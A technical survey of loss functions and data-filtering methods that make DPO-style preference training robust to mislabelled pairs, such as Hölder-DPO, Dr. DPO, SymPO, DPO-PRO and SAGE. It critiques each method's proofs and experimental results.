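A logistic regression predicts εₓ from the lengths of the two responses, their log-probabilities under the model, and their implicit rewards. For each of these, it uses the average over the two responses and the absolute difference between them, neither of which depends on which response the labeller chose. The idea is that labellers make more mistakes when texts are long, hard to read or close in quality.

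With p = σ(m), the pair weight is

(1 − p) · (1 − 2εₓ)p / [(1 − 2εₓ)p + εₓ].

At εₓ = 0.2, the weight peaks at one third when the margin is about −0.7, then falls towards zero as the model contradicts the label more strongly. At εₓ = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 it trains the model towards the opposite label.

The method has to learn both the labeller's true preferences and the flip rates, and it can't separate them using the labels alone. A recorded preference with probability 0.74 could mean that the true preference had probability 0.9 and the flip rate was 0.2, or that they were 0.1 and 0.8. Xu and colleagues prove two results, each of which assumes that the other half of the problem is solved: the loss recovers the clean-data solution if the flip model is correct, and the flip model converges if the language model already predicts the true preferences.

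They train the language model briefly, fit the flip model to it, and then alternate between the two. Skipping the initial fit cut accuracy from 98.6% to 85.0% at 20% flips on HH_Golden, a dataset with a large quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, face the same ambiguity with a method that uses no features and gives each pair its own reliability weight. They start from an ordinary DPO fit so that the method initially treats most labels as correct.

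In the table above, flipping-aware DPO is about as accurate at 40% flips as at 20%. On HH_Golden at 40%, its accuracy was 98.8% and its win rate 78.6%, compared with 58.6% and 26.9% for DPO. But the simulated errors suited the method. Xu and colleagues used a randomly initialised logistic model, built on the same kinds of feature as the method, to assign each pair a flip probability, and flipped every pair above 0.8. Errors that follow such a sharp rule are much easier to learn than those caused by a labeller's lapses of attention. To make the test harder, they gave the method only the length features, but these were evidently enough.

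Of these tests, the one on UltraFeedback without added label flips is closest to ordinary use. On that test, the method was about five points more accurate than DPO but had almost the same win rate. It is therefore most promising for a dataset whose errors have a known cause, such as labellers who tire of long texts.

### Dynamic target margins

Some methods adjust for ambiguous pairs without estimating a flip rate. γ-PO, from Sun and colleagues, subtracts a target γᵢ from each pair's margin m, so the loss is −log σ(m − γᵢ) and the pair's weight is σ(γᵢ − m). SimPO uses the same fixed target for every pair. γ-PO keeps the average target fixed but lowers the target for pairs with low margins and raises it for pairs with high ones. A penalty keeps the targets from spreading too far apart.

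Lowering the target reduces the weight of undecided pairs but hardly affects pairs whose labels strongly conflict with the model's predictions. If the target drops from 1 to 0.5, the weight of a pair at margin 0 falls from 0.73 to 0.62, while the weight of a pair at margin −5 stays above 0.99. A flipped label on a clear comparison therefore keeps nearly all its weight.

Sun and colleagues describe γ-PO as label smoothing that adapts to each pair. Their derivation assumes that the change in target is much smaller than the margin, which is least true of ambiguous pairs. They also match the values of the two losses but not their slopes, so a lowered target on a pair with a positive margin corresponds to a negative smoothing rate.

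Adding γ-PO to SimPO raised the average benchmark score by 2.1 to 5.8 points on four models and increased training time by about 0.5%. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, Mistral-7B averaged 24.7 with SimPO plus γ-PO, 24.1 with SimPO plus label smoothing, and 23.1 with SimPO alone. The standard error of a single benchmark score was about 1.4 points, so these three averages don't establish a ranking.

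### DPO-PRO: hedging against uncertain preferences

DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from an estimated probability q that the first response is better. The estimate can come from several labellers' votes, repeated queries to an AI judge or a reward model. The method then trains against the worst probability p that satisfies

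(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1 − q),

where ρ sets how much error to allow for. The worst p is always the one furthest from the model's current belief. Since ℓ(−m) − ℓ(m) = m, the result is the ordinary DPO loss averaged over the two possible labels, plus a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) times the size of the margin. (The penalty is capped so that p stays between 0 and 1.)

The penalty is largest for uncertain pairs. At ρ = 0.1, a pair with q = 0.9 has a best margin of 1.42, compared with 2.20 under DPO. For any q between about 0.35 and 0.65, the best margin is zero, so the model learns no preference. With binary labels, where q is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes and the method reduces to DPO. It therefore can't help with a dataset that records only which response won, unless the developer first smooths the labels. A related method, *TPO* (2026), protects against wrong labels using a different measure of distance,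 and its best margin stays finite even when every label is recorded as certain.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with a model of about three billion parameters, mixing each preference probability with its opposite. The table shows win rates computed with a reward model, and the DPO-PRO results use the best of three values of ρ. Dr. DPO is a DPO variant that gives less weight to pairs with a high loss.

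| Method | No noise | 30% switched | 60% switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO | 32.6 | 27.8 | 24.1 |

The paper's text describes DPO-PRO as better at every noise level by this measure, but both alternatives scored higher at 30%. DPO-PRO's advantage is clearest at 60%, where the labels favour the worse response on average, so any method that learns less from them should do better.

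In a second test, a model wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls to mothers. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% with clean preferences to 63.9% with 30% noise, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Noise should not nearly double a method's win rate, so the measurements probably vary too much between runs to show how well the hedge works.

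## Losses that discount labels the model strongly contradicts

DPO gives a pair more weight the more strongly the model contradicts its label, and robust DPO gives such pairs still more. Beyond a certain margin, Hölder-DPO, Dr. DPO and most versions of SymPO instead give a pair less weight as the contradiction grows. Tukey's biweight has the same redescending influence in regression. None of these three methods requires the developer to supply a flip rate, and Fujisawa and colleagues also use Hölder-DPO to estimate it.

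### From DPO to Hölder-DPO

Let s = σ(m), the probability the model gives to the recorded label. DPO minimises the average of −log s. Up to a constant that depends only on the data, this average is a KL divergence between the data and the model, so DPO fits the model to the labels as recorded, including the wrong ones. A few wrong labels can distort the fit because −log s grows without limit as s approaches zero.

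Fujisawa and colleagues replace the KL divergence with one from the Hölder family, which uses powers of s instead of its logarithm. They choose the density power divergence, which dates from 1998. Up to a constant, it is

γ · ∫ s^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) · E[s^γ],

where E is the average over the data, the integral runs over all possible data points, and γ sets how strongly the loss discounts unlikely labels. Nobody can compute that integral for text, so they replace it with another average over the training pairs. The loss on one pair is then

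γ · s^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) · s^γ.

At the default γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss for a pair is 2s³ − 3s², where s is the sigmoid of the pair's margin. This loss always lies between −1 and 0. Lowering a pair's margin from −5 to −50 raises its DPO loss from 5 to 50 but barely changes its Hölder-DPO loss, which is already almost 0.

Differentiating in the margin gives the pair weight γ(1 + γ) · s^γ · (1 − s)².

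| Loss | m = −5 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.993 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1 | 0.013 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.0003 | 0.066 | 0.375 | 0.066 | 0.0003 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 8 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.003 |

The weight is largest at a margin of log(γ/2). At γ = 2 this margin is zero, so pairs with no preference either way get the most weight. At γ = 8 it is 1.39, and a pair that the model already ranks as labelled can get five times the weight of a pair at zero margin. In the earlier example of 95 pairs at margin 3 and 5 pairs at margin −3, the 5 contradicted pairs get 51% of the total weight under DPO and 5% under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2.

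### What the redescending proof assumes

The proof starts from a model at the clean optimum and adds a small share of flipped pairs. To first order, the parameters move by a fixed matrix times the average of s^γ · (1 − s) · v over those pairs. As the flips become more extreme, s goes to 0 and 1 − s goes to 1. If v has a limited length, the product vanishes. DPO lacks the factor s^γ, so its influence settles at a constant. (The weight in the table has a second factor of 1 − s because the training loss also replaces the integral with an average over the pairs. This doesn't change the limit.)

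The result requires that the log-probability gradients have a fixed maximum length, that the model can represent the clean preferences exactly, and that the curvature at the optimum is invertible. The proof covers only an infinitesimal share of flipped labels and a model already at the clean optimum, so it doesn't show that training on a dataset with 30% wrong labels will reach that optimum.

In their published proof, Fujisawa and colleagues argue that two terms of the gradient must each be zero at the optimum because they add up to zero, which doesn't follow. The loss in their code avoids this problem. Both of its terms are averages over training pairs, so only their sum has to be zero, and the influence of a flipped pair is proportional to that pair's gradient.

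### Dr. DPO already had this property

Fujisawa and colleagues say that no earlier alignment method redescends. They are right about DPO, IPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO, but the claim fails for Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024 with the objective

−β′ · log(average of s^(1/β′)).

Differentiating it gives the pair weight

s^(1/β′) · (1 − s) / (average of s^(1/β′) over the data).

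At the default β′ = 1, the numerator is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at margin 0 and 0.007 at margin −5. The numerator goes to zero as the model contradicts the label more strongly, but the denominator doesn't because most of the data are clean.

The error is in Appendix G.4 of the Hölder-DPO paper. The proof starts with the correct denominator, an average over the whole dataset, but the theorem uses an average over the flipped pairs alone. With only one flipped pair, the numerator and denominator then cancel, leaving DPO's weight. With the correct denominator, Dr. DPO's influence is proportional to s^(1/β′) · (1 − s) · v. The paper's theorem for Hölder-DPO gives the same expression, with γ = 1/β′.

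Other earlier losses redescend too. At γ = 1, the Hölder-DPO loss is s² − 2s = (1 − s)² − 1, which is the Savage loss minus a constant. Tang and colleagues had already listed the Savage loss among their preference losses. The exact noisy-label loss, which Xu and colleagues later used with a separate flip rate for each pair, redescends whenever the assumed rate is between 0 and one half.

Dr. DPO trains on the reweighting of the data that makes the recorded labels look most likely. Its name, short for "distributionally robustifying", suggests the opposite, which is training against the least favourable reweighting. Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a clean pair whose log-likelihood is −0.1 and a flipped pair at −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the pairs' DPO weights are multiplied by about 2 and 0. At the default of 1, they are multiplied by only 1.4 and 0.6, so the flipped pair is discounted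 much less than the example suggests.

Implementations usually compute the average in the denominator over a single batch. If the batch has only one pair, the factor is always 1 and Dr. DPO is identical to DPO. Gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several small batches before each update, doesn't help unless the code also pools the averages. In their dialogue experiments, Fujisawa and colleagues used batches of four pairs and accumulated gradients over eight batches, so an ordinary implementation would have compared each pair with only three others. This may have put Dr. DPO at a disadvantage.

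Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data with labels flipped at random. They measured the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Robust DPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
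| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO's ranking accuracy is about three points higher than DPO's in both settings. The win rates are harder to interpret, because Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the labels were made wrong, even though its accuracy fell by seven. On Llama-2-13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons, against 60.5% for robust DPO and 59.1% for DPO. Kim and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback was less encouraging, because Dr. DPO stayed within one point of DPO at every noise level.

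### Symmetric losses

SymPO, from Nishimori and colleagues, uses losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant K. If labels flip at random with probability ε, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(m) + εK.

With a symmetric loss, randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels shrinks the expected loss and shifts it by a constant, so the best model is the same as with clean labels as long as ε is below one half. Robust DPO achieves a similar result by correcting the loss, but the correction requires knowing ε.

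The sigmoid loss, 1 − s, is symmetric, and it redescends because its weight is s(1 − s). Over a full dataset, Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 has the same best model, because both maximise the average of s. Hölder-DPO's default loss, 2s³ − 3s², is also symmetric, because its values at m and −m always add up to −1. This symmetry is enough to show that the loss resists random flips at γ = 2, without the assumptions of the redescending proof.

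A symmetric loss need not redescend, however. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, gives every pair the same weight throughout training, much like DPO in the limit of very small β. It is essentially the only convex symmetric loss. Symmetry requires ℓ(m) = K − ℓ(−m), and if ℓ is convex, the right side is concave, so ℓ must be a straight line.

Nishimori and colleagues also consider errors that favour one side, such as an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's regardless of quality. They argue that such errors are equivalent to symmetric noise, because swapping the positions of the two responses at random leaves the loss unchanged. In their example, the first response is truly better in 80% of the pairs, and these have no label errors. The other 20% have an error rate of 50%, so the equivalent symmetric rate is 10%.

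The swap leaves the loss unchanged, but it doesn't make the errors independent of content. If GPT-4's answers always come first, pairs where GPT-4's answer is better keep their full strength, while pairs where GPT-3's is better keep only 1 − 2ε of theirs, which is one fifth at an error rate ε of 40%. A model that has to compromise between the two groups will then favour GPT-4's answers. If the annotator chooses GPT-4 every time, the error rate on the second group is 100%, which is outside the range the theory allows.

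### Margins that no longer measure preference strength

The theory behind SymPO guarantees a correct ranking of responses but not correct probabilities. Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a learned reward ranks all responses in their true order, the policy that is optimal for it earns a higher true reward than the reference model. This guarantee is useful but modest, because it doesn't compare the policy with one trained by DPO.

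The fitted margins can be extreme. If response A wins a share p of its comparisons with B, the average symmetric loss is (2p − 1) · ℓ(m) plus a constant. For the sigmoid loss and for Hölder-DPO at γ = 2, the best margin is therefore infinite whenever p is above one half. A response that wins 52 of 100 comparisons gets the same infinite target as one that wins all 100. DPO's best margin is infinite only when the labels are unanimous, and Hölder-DPO at γ = 1 has the same best margin as DPO. In practice, early stopping and shared parameters keep the margins finite.

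Kawashima and Fujisawa (2016), in *Robust and Sparse Regression via γ-divergence*, studied a related loss with two parts (this is Hironori Fujisawa, not the Fujisawa of Hölder-DPO). The first part, −(1/γ) · log(average of s^γ), is the Dr. DPO objective with γ = 1/β′. The second part includes the model's probability for every possible outcome, which for two labels means s^(1+γ) + (1 − s)^(1+γ). Together, the two parts recover the true probabilities from clean data. Dr. DPO has no second part, and Hölder-DPO's training loss includes only the term for the recorded label.

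This matters most where people really disagree. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their approach treats the majority view in the training data as the truth and the minority view as noise. They consider this reasonable for reducing toxicity or following instructions, but think it could be harmful for questions of opinion.

### Estimating the share of wrong labels without clean data

If a loss ignores wrong labels completely, the model in effect fits only the clean share of the data, 1 − ε. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model's probability s by an unknown factor ξ and solve for the best-fitting value, which is the average of s^γ divided by the integral of s^(1+γ). Then 1 − ξ estimates ε. They compare the divergence they use with the pseudo-spherical score, which is also in the Hölder family and also robust, but ξ cancels out of that score and so can't be estimated.

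The derivation runs into trouble when the average over training pairs replaces the integral. Since s is never above 1, the ratio is then never below 1, and the estimated clean share would be at least 100%. They fix this by multiplying by the average of s, which gives

estimated ε = 1 − (average of s) · (average of s^γ) / (average of s^(1+γ)).

(The main text prints the estimate as the minimum of 0 and this quantity. It should be the maximum, since the minimum is always 0.)

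The corrected formula gives the right answer when s is 1 for every clean pair and 0 for every flipped one. In general, it equals the covariance of s and s^γ divided by the average of s^(1+γ), so it measures how much the model's confidence varies across the pairs. Wrong labels increase this variation, but so do ordinary differences in difficulty. The table shows invented cases at γ = 2.

| Values of s | True share flipped | Estimate |
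|---|---|---|
| 80% of pairs at 1, 20% flipped pairs at 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 80% at 0.9, 20% flipped pairs at 0.1 | 20% | 18% |
| 80% at 0.7, 20% flipped pairs at 0.3 | 20% | 9% |
| 60% at 0.75, 40% flipped pairs at 0.25 | 40% | 23% |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.5, none flipped | 0% | 13% |

The estimate is too low when the model has only partly separated right labels from wrong ones. At the start of training, when every s is one half, it is 0 regardless of the data. If the dataset has many close calls, the estimate can be well above zero even when every label is correct.

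To find the suspect pairs, Fujisawa and colleagues sort the dataset by s after training and flag the Nε̂ pairs with the lowest s, where N is the number of pairs and ε̂ is the estimate. This needs only forward passes. The ranking doesn't require Hölder-DPO, since any model trained on preference pairs can supply s, but the loss may improve the ranking by preventing the model from learning the wrong labels.

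### Tests with planted flips

In the first test, GPT-2 large wrote four continuations of each film review opening, and a sentiment classifier ranked them. Fujisawa and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1 and trained on 10,000 of them, with 10% to 40% of the labels flipped. Across ten seeds, Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO at every flip rate. It also kept improving after the other methods had levelled off.

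The estimated share of wrong labels was accurate up to a true share of 20% and then flattened out. The next table shows how the results depend on γ when the true share is 40%. The last column is the estimated share times the precision, divided by 40%.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated share flipped | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flipped pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.898 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
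| 2 | 0.942 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 31% | 89% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

At the default setting, the flags are precise but miss nearly half the flipped labels. Deleting the flagged pairs would lower the share of wrong labels from 40% to about 24%, compared with about 10% at γ = 6. But the estimated share for this dataset ranges from 24% to 44% depending on γ, and nobody could have used these estimates to choose γ = 6 without knowing the true share. The method can therefore run without clean labels, but they would help in choosing γ.

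On Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's data in which GPT-4 rewrote low-quality responses, the estimates and the detection were nearly perfect at every flip rate from 0 to 40%. Hölder-DPO also had the highest win rate with both models tested. With Phi-2, it was the only method to win more than half of its comparisons with the GPT-4 responses. Flips are unusually easy to find in this dataset because the chosen and rejected responses often come from different writers, so a model can recognise a swapped pair by its style.

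The third test used OASST1, a collection of multilingual conversations, with 40% of the labels flipped.

| Method | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| Robust DPO | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

The two redescending methods came first and second on both models, which fits the theory better than it fits the claim that only Hölder-DPO redescends. The paper gives no error bars for these results. It describes the judge as GPT-4, but its appendix lists gpt-4.1-nano, a much smaller model.

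### Cleaning Anthropic's helpful and harmless data

Fujisawa and colleagues then applied Hölder-DPO to the original Anthropic data, with no planted flips. The estimated share of wrong labels was about 25%, the highest of the three datasets they tried. That agrees with earlier reports of more than 25% inconsistent labels, but the estimate is weak evidence by itself. With the same γ, the estimate for film reviews with 40% wrong labels was only 24%, and the example above shows that close calls alone can produce an estimate of 13%.

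Removing the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged improved the win rate of every method. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data both did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the raw data. If the result holds up, a developer can use Hölder-DPO once as a filter and then train with a standard loss. Filtering is also easier to audit than discounting pairs during training, because someone can read the pairs that were removed. But the paper doesn't compare the filter with deleting the pairs that an ordinary DPO model ranks lowest, so the gain may not depend on the Hölder-DPO loss.

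Fujisawa and colleagues print two of the removed pairs in their appendix. In one, a user asks how to take an illegal drug, and in the other, a user asks where to hide a camera among someone's belongings. Both responses in each pair go along with the request, and the labeller chose the less informative one. These labels are probably right as judgements of harmlessness, which the dataset also contains, but the paper calls them flipped because the other response is more helpful. A filter that learns mostly from pairs about helpfulness could therefore delete the pairs that train a model to be cautious, and a judge that rewards helpful answers would score the result as an improvement.

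### The first steps decide which labels look wrong

A redescending loss discounts labels that the current model strongly contradicts, but at the first step of DPO-style training every margin is zero, so the model contradicts none. If labels are flipped at random and fewer than half are wrong, the early updates still favour the correct labels, and the loss soon gives the wrong ones less weight. If the wrong labels share a pattern, such as a preference for long answers, the model may learn that pattern first, and the loss will then discount the correct labels that conflict with it.

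The earlier example with one very long vector shows how sensitive this can be. Under DPO, one mislabelled pair with a vector 50 times as long as the others cancelled nearly all the effect of 90 wins (margin θ) and 10 defeats (margin −θ). Under Hölder-DPO with γ = 2, the hundred ordinary pairs at first pull θ up by a net 80 units and the long pair pulls it down by 50, so θ rises. The long pair's margin falls 50 times as fast as θ rises, so that pair's weight vanishes almost immediately.

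If the vector is 100 times as long, the long pair dominates the first step and θ falls. It stops at about −0.007, where the long pair's pull, reduced by its lower weight, balances that of the other pairs. If training started from any θ above 0.007, it would learn the correct preference. Both outcomes are stable, and you can't tell from the training loss alone which is right.

Kawashima and Fujisawa likewise warn that the starting value matters for their non-convex fit. Luo and colleagues' proof requires only that their initial DPO fit points in roughly the right direction, but they note that even a minority of flips can prevent this if the flips are related to the content of the pairs. Training too briefly is also a risk. In their language-model tests, 17% to 42% of the pairs flagged after one epoch were truly flipped, compared with 24% to 50% after the second.

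### When a wrong label looks plausible

Hölder-DPO's estimate of the flip rate assumes what Fujisawa and colleagues call tail contamination, which means that the average of s^γ over flipped pairs is close to zero under the clean model. This is often reasonable in ordinary regression, because a faulty measurement can lie any distance from the fit. But a preference has only two possible labels, so a flip can look implausible only if the comparison was clear. For a flipped label, s² is 0.002 if the clean margin is 3, 0.07 if it is 1, and 0.20 if it is 0.2, which is close to the 0.25 of an undecided pair.

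Kawashima and Fujisawa show that robustness can hold despite a large share of outliers, even when that share varies with the input. But when the share varies, their argument requires a model such as normally distributed errors around a regression line, which binary labels don't fit. The result therefore doesn't cover annotators who make more mistakes on some kinds of prompt than on others.

No choice of loss can reliably identify flipped labels when margins are small. Luo and colleagues calculate the lowest possible error rate for identifying a flip from one label, assuming that the true margin m is known and that flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand. This rate is 1/(1 + e^|m|), which is 27% at a margin of 1, 5% at 3 and 0.7% at 5. Finding every flip among n pairs with near certainty requires all the margins to exceed roughly log n, or 9.2 for 10,000 pairs.

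Their results on UltraFeedback are a better guide to ordinary data than those on Golden HH. With 10% to 30% of labels flipped at random, their method flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. The method uses a different loss from Hölder-DPO, so the comparison isn't direct, but both rely on the model's margins to separate right labels from wrong ones. The margins evidently separated them poorly in that experiment.

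## Telling a wrong label from a hard but useful pair

Hölder-DPO gives almost no weight to a pair that the model confidently ranks in the opposite order to its label. SAGE (Stability-Aware Gradient Efficiency), a method for training models on mathematical reasoning, gives such pairs the highest priority. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SAGE, calls these pairs "stable confident errors", meaning that the model is reliably wrong about them. Each approach can be right for its own data, because the best treatment depends on how often labels are wrong.

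### How SAGE scores a pair

Let p = σ(m) be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The slope of the logistic loss in the margin has size 1 − p, and its curvature is p(1 − p). SAGE divides the squared slope by the curvature:

(1 − p)² / [p(1 − p)] = (1 − p) / p.

The ratio is 99 at p = 0.01, 1 at p = 0.5, where the model favors neither response, and 0.01 at p = 0.99. A small constant in the denominator keeps it finite. SAGE trains with noise-contrastive alignment, a method related to DPO that has separate loss terms for the chosen and rejected responses. It therefore computes the ratio for each response, adds the two and divides the sum by the responses' total length in tokens. Every 25 steps, it scores a new pool of pairs using only forward passes and trains on the highest-scoring ones. It keeps the whole pool at first and only the top 40% by the end.

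The justification comes from Newton's method, in which half the ratio estimates how much one ideal step would reduce the loss. The estimate is poor for extreme pairs. At p = 0.01, it predicts a reduction of 49.5 when the loss is only 4.6. The ratio falls steadily as p rises, so it ranks single responses exactly as their loss does, although Wu, Cai and colleagues present the curvature as a separate check on stability. SAGE's selection differs from selection by loss only in how it combines the two responses and corrects for length.

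### What the SAGE experiments found

The dataset had 4,134 pairs of solutions to math problems. Wu, Cai and colleagues kept only pairs whose final answers differed. For 2,475 pairs, they had a small model attempt the problem and used its wrong answer as the rejected response. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 37.3% on eight benchmarks with SAGE and 36.1% with all the pairs, over five seeds. Three larger models, each run once, gained 1.0 to 2.4 points.

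The ranking of pairs changed a lot during training, and the rank correlation between steps 50 and 250 fell below 0.5. A list of suspected label errors based on p will go out of date just as quickly.

Wu, Cai and colleagues also measured each pair's curvature along its own gradient. Steps that included high-curvature pairs had a gradient spike (a norm more than twice the recent median) 21% of the time, compared with 5% for the pairs SAGE kept. They conclude that curvature causes the instability, but long vectors could explain the spikes equally well, because a pair with a long vector v tends to have both a large gradient and a high measured curvature.

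The ablations are also weak evidence about curvature. Removing it from the selection score lowered results on four benchmarks by 1.0 to 2.9 points, and removing the slope lowered them by 0.8 to 2.3. The largest drops were on two tests with 272 and 395 problems, where sampling error alone is about 2.5 points. On the smaller test, the version without curvature scored 17.3 and selection by current loss scored 19.8, although the two should choose similar pairs. The experiments also don't isolate the most strongly contradicted pairs. Some of SAGE's gain may come from skipping pairs that the model has already learned.

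### What Bayes' rule adds

Suppose that p is the probability that an error-free labelling process would have produced the recorded label, and that labels flip at random at rate ε. Bayes' rule gives

odds that the label is wrong = ε/(1 − ε) × (1 − p)/p.

The second factor is the ratio SAGE uses to find useful pairs. The model's disagreement therefore raises the odds of a wrong label by that same ratio. The table gives the probability that the label is wrong.

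| p | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 8% | 32% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 91% | 98% | 99.7% |

A label is more likely wrong than right once p falls below ε, the fraction of labels that are flipped. At p = 0.01, discarding the pair makes sense if 5% of labels are flipped, but if only 0.1% are flipped, it would usually throw away a correct label that the model has yet to learn.

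The exact noisy-label loss described earlier already makes this adjustment. Each pair's weight is the pull from a correct label averaged with the opposite pull from a flipped one, using their probabilities under Bayes' rule. At p = 0.01, the weight is 0.15 if 5% of labels are flipped and 0.90 if 0.1% are. The weight peaks at a margin of about −1.5 in the first case and −3.5 in the second, so with cleaner labels it keeps rising for harder pairs before it starts to fall. Hölder-DPO's weight peaks at a margin of zero by default, whatever the flip rate, so it starts to fall too early for a dataset of reliably checked answers.

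A developer therefore needs to know how the labels were made. When code checks final answers, flipped labels come mainly from faulty reference answers or from failures to recognise equivalent ones, and a small audit can measure how common these are. Human votes are less reliable. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 73% among OpenAI's labellers and 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If all the disagreement among OpenAI's labellers came from independent mistakes, each labeller would be wrong about 16% of the time. That overestimates the flip rate, because some of the disagreement reflects real differences in judgement.

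### When the model's probability is misleading

In the formula, p is the probability of a label without labeling errors, but a model trained on noisy labels estimates the probability of the recorded label, errors included. With 5% random flips, a model calibrated to the recorded labels gives no label a probability below 5%. An error-free probability of 0.01 would appear as 0.059, and putting 0.059 into the formula gives a 46% chance of error when the right answer is 84%. Subtracting ε from the model's probability and dividing by 1 − 2ε recovers p.

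DPO's σ(m) may not be calibrated to any labels, because it also depends on β and on how long training has run. Before using σ(m) in the formula, a developer should compare it with a sample of trusted labels and rescale it to match.

Bias is harder to correct. Suppose a model has learned to favour long answers and assigns a probability of 0.01 to a label that prefers a short answer, when careful judges would choose the short answer 60% of the time. At a 5% flip rate, the formula gives an 84% chance that the label is wrong, but the true chance is 3%. A filter built on this model would delete the pairs that could correct the model's bias. Checking calibration separately for short and long chosen answers would reveal the problem, but a single check over the whole dataset might miss it.

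Memorisation causes the opposite error. After several passes over the data, a model can give wrong labels a high probability, and the formula then fails to flag them. Scoring each pair with a model that has not trained on it fixes this.

### Preference strength in 2024

Much of the later work on filtering pairs follows a study by Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, changing only the order of the training pairs. They defined a pair's preference strength as the reward difference between its chosen and rejected responses, averaged across the ten models. About 25% of the pairs had a negative strength, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

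They then sorted the data by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the bottom 20% did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as chance. Flipping the labels of the bottom 20% made those pairs useful for training. Training on the top tenth alone did not produce the best model, because the models quickly learned superficial patterns from it.

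This result partly follows from the selection, because pairs chosen for contradicting the ensemble will tend to teach a new model the opposite of what the ensemble learned, whether their labels are mistakes or minority judgements. GPT-4's labels give more independent evidence. On validation pairs, they matched the original labels for 16.4% of the 500 weakest pairs, 54.4% of those with strength near zero and 95.6% of the 500 strongest. That supports using strength to find errors, although GPT-4's labels may reflect the same preferences as the majority's. All ten models were also trained on the same labels, so averaging them reduces random variation between runs but leaves any bias in the data uncorrected.

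Evaluation on noisy labels hid the benefit of the correction. The uncorrected reward model did best on the original, noisy validation labels, but its performance was lower and less stable on labels from GPT-4. This suggests that it had partly learned to predict the labeling errors.

### Difficult pairs with correct labels

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that many pairs hurt training because they are too hard for the model. They split the dataset in half, train a DPO model on each half and use it to score the other half, so that no model scores pairs it may have memorised. They do this three times and average each pair's loss. Models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run, so a pair's difficulty is not an accident of one run.

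Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1 to 27.1, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2 to 24.9. Flipping labels that a separate reward model scored as wrong added less than one point. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers, and Mistral's score without the length correction rose more, from 12.5 to 28.9.

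To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, they flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of a smaller, curated dataset. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs, so they conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause of the drop. The result makes it unlikely that most of those labels were wrong, but a large minority could have been. If 30% had been wrong, flipping every label in the group would have left 70% wrong. Wang and colleagues flipped a smaller group in a noisier dataset, so their success with flipping doesn't contradict this result.

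Comparing models of different sizes provides better evidence. The best share of the data to train on was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A flipped label is wrong for a model of any size, so at least some of the pairs that hurt the small model were probably correct but too hard. *Learning More from Less* (2026) also suggests that correct pairs can be too hard. It used pairs of charts that differed only in details that changed the answer, and DPO did worse on the most similar pairs than on the least similar ones.

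Gao and colleagues discard pairs with a high loss, while SAGE selects them, but the two methods measure loss at different times. SAGE scores a pair during training, when a high loss may only mean that the model hasn't learned it yet. Gao and colleagues score it after training on other data, so a high loss means that those data did not lead the model to agree with the recorded label. A pair with a high loss during training but a low held-out loss is a good candidate for more training. If both are high, someone should read the pair, since its label could be wrong, too hard for the model or a rare but legitimate preference. If the pairs with the highest and lowest influence include a mix of such cases, that would help explain the earlier finding that pairs of middling influence train best.

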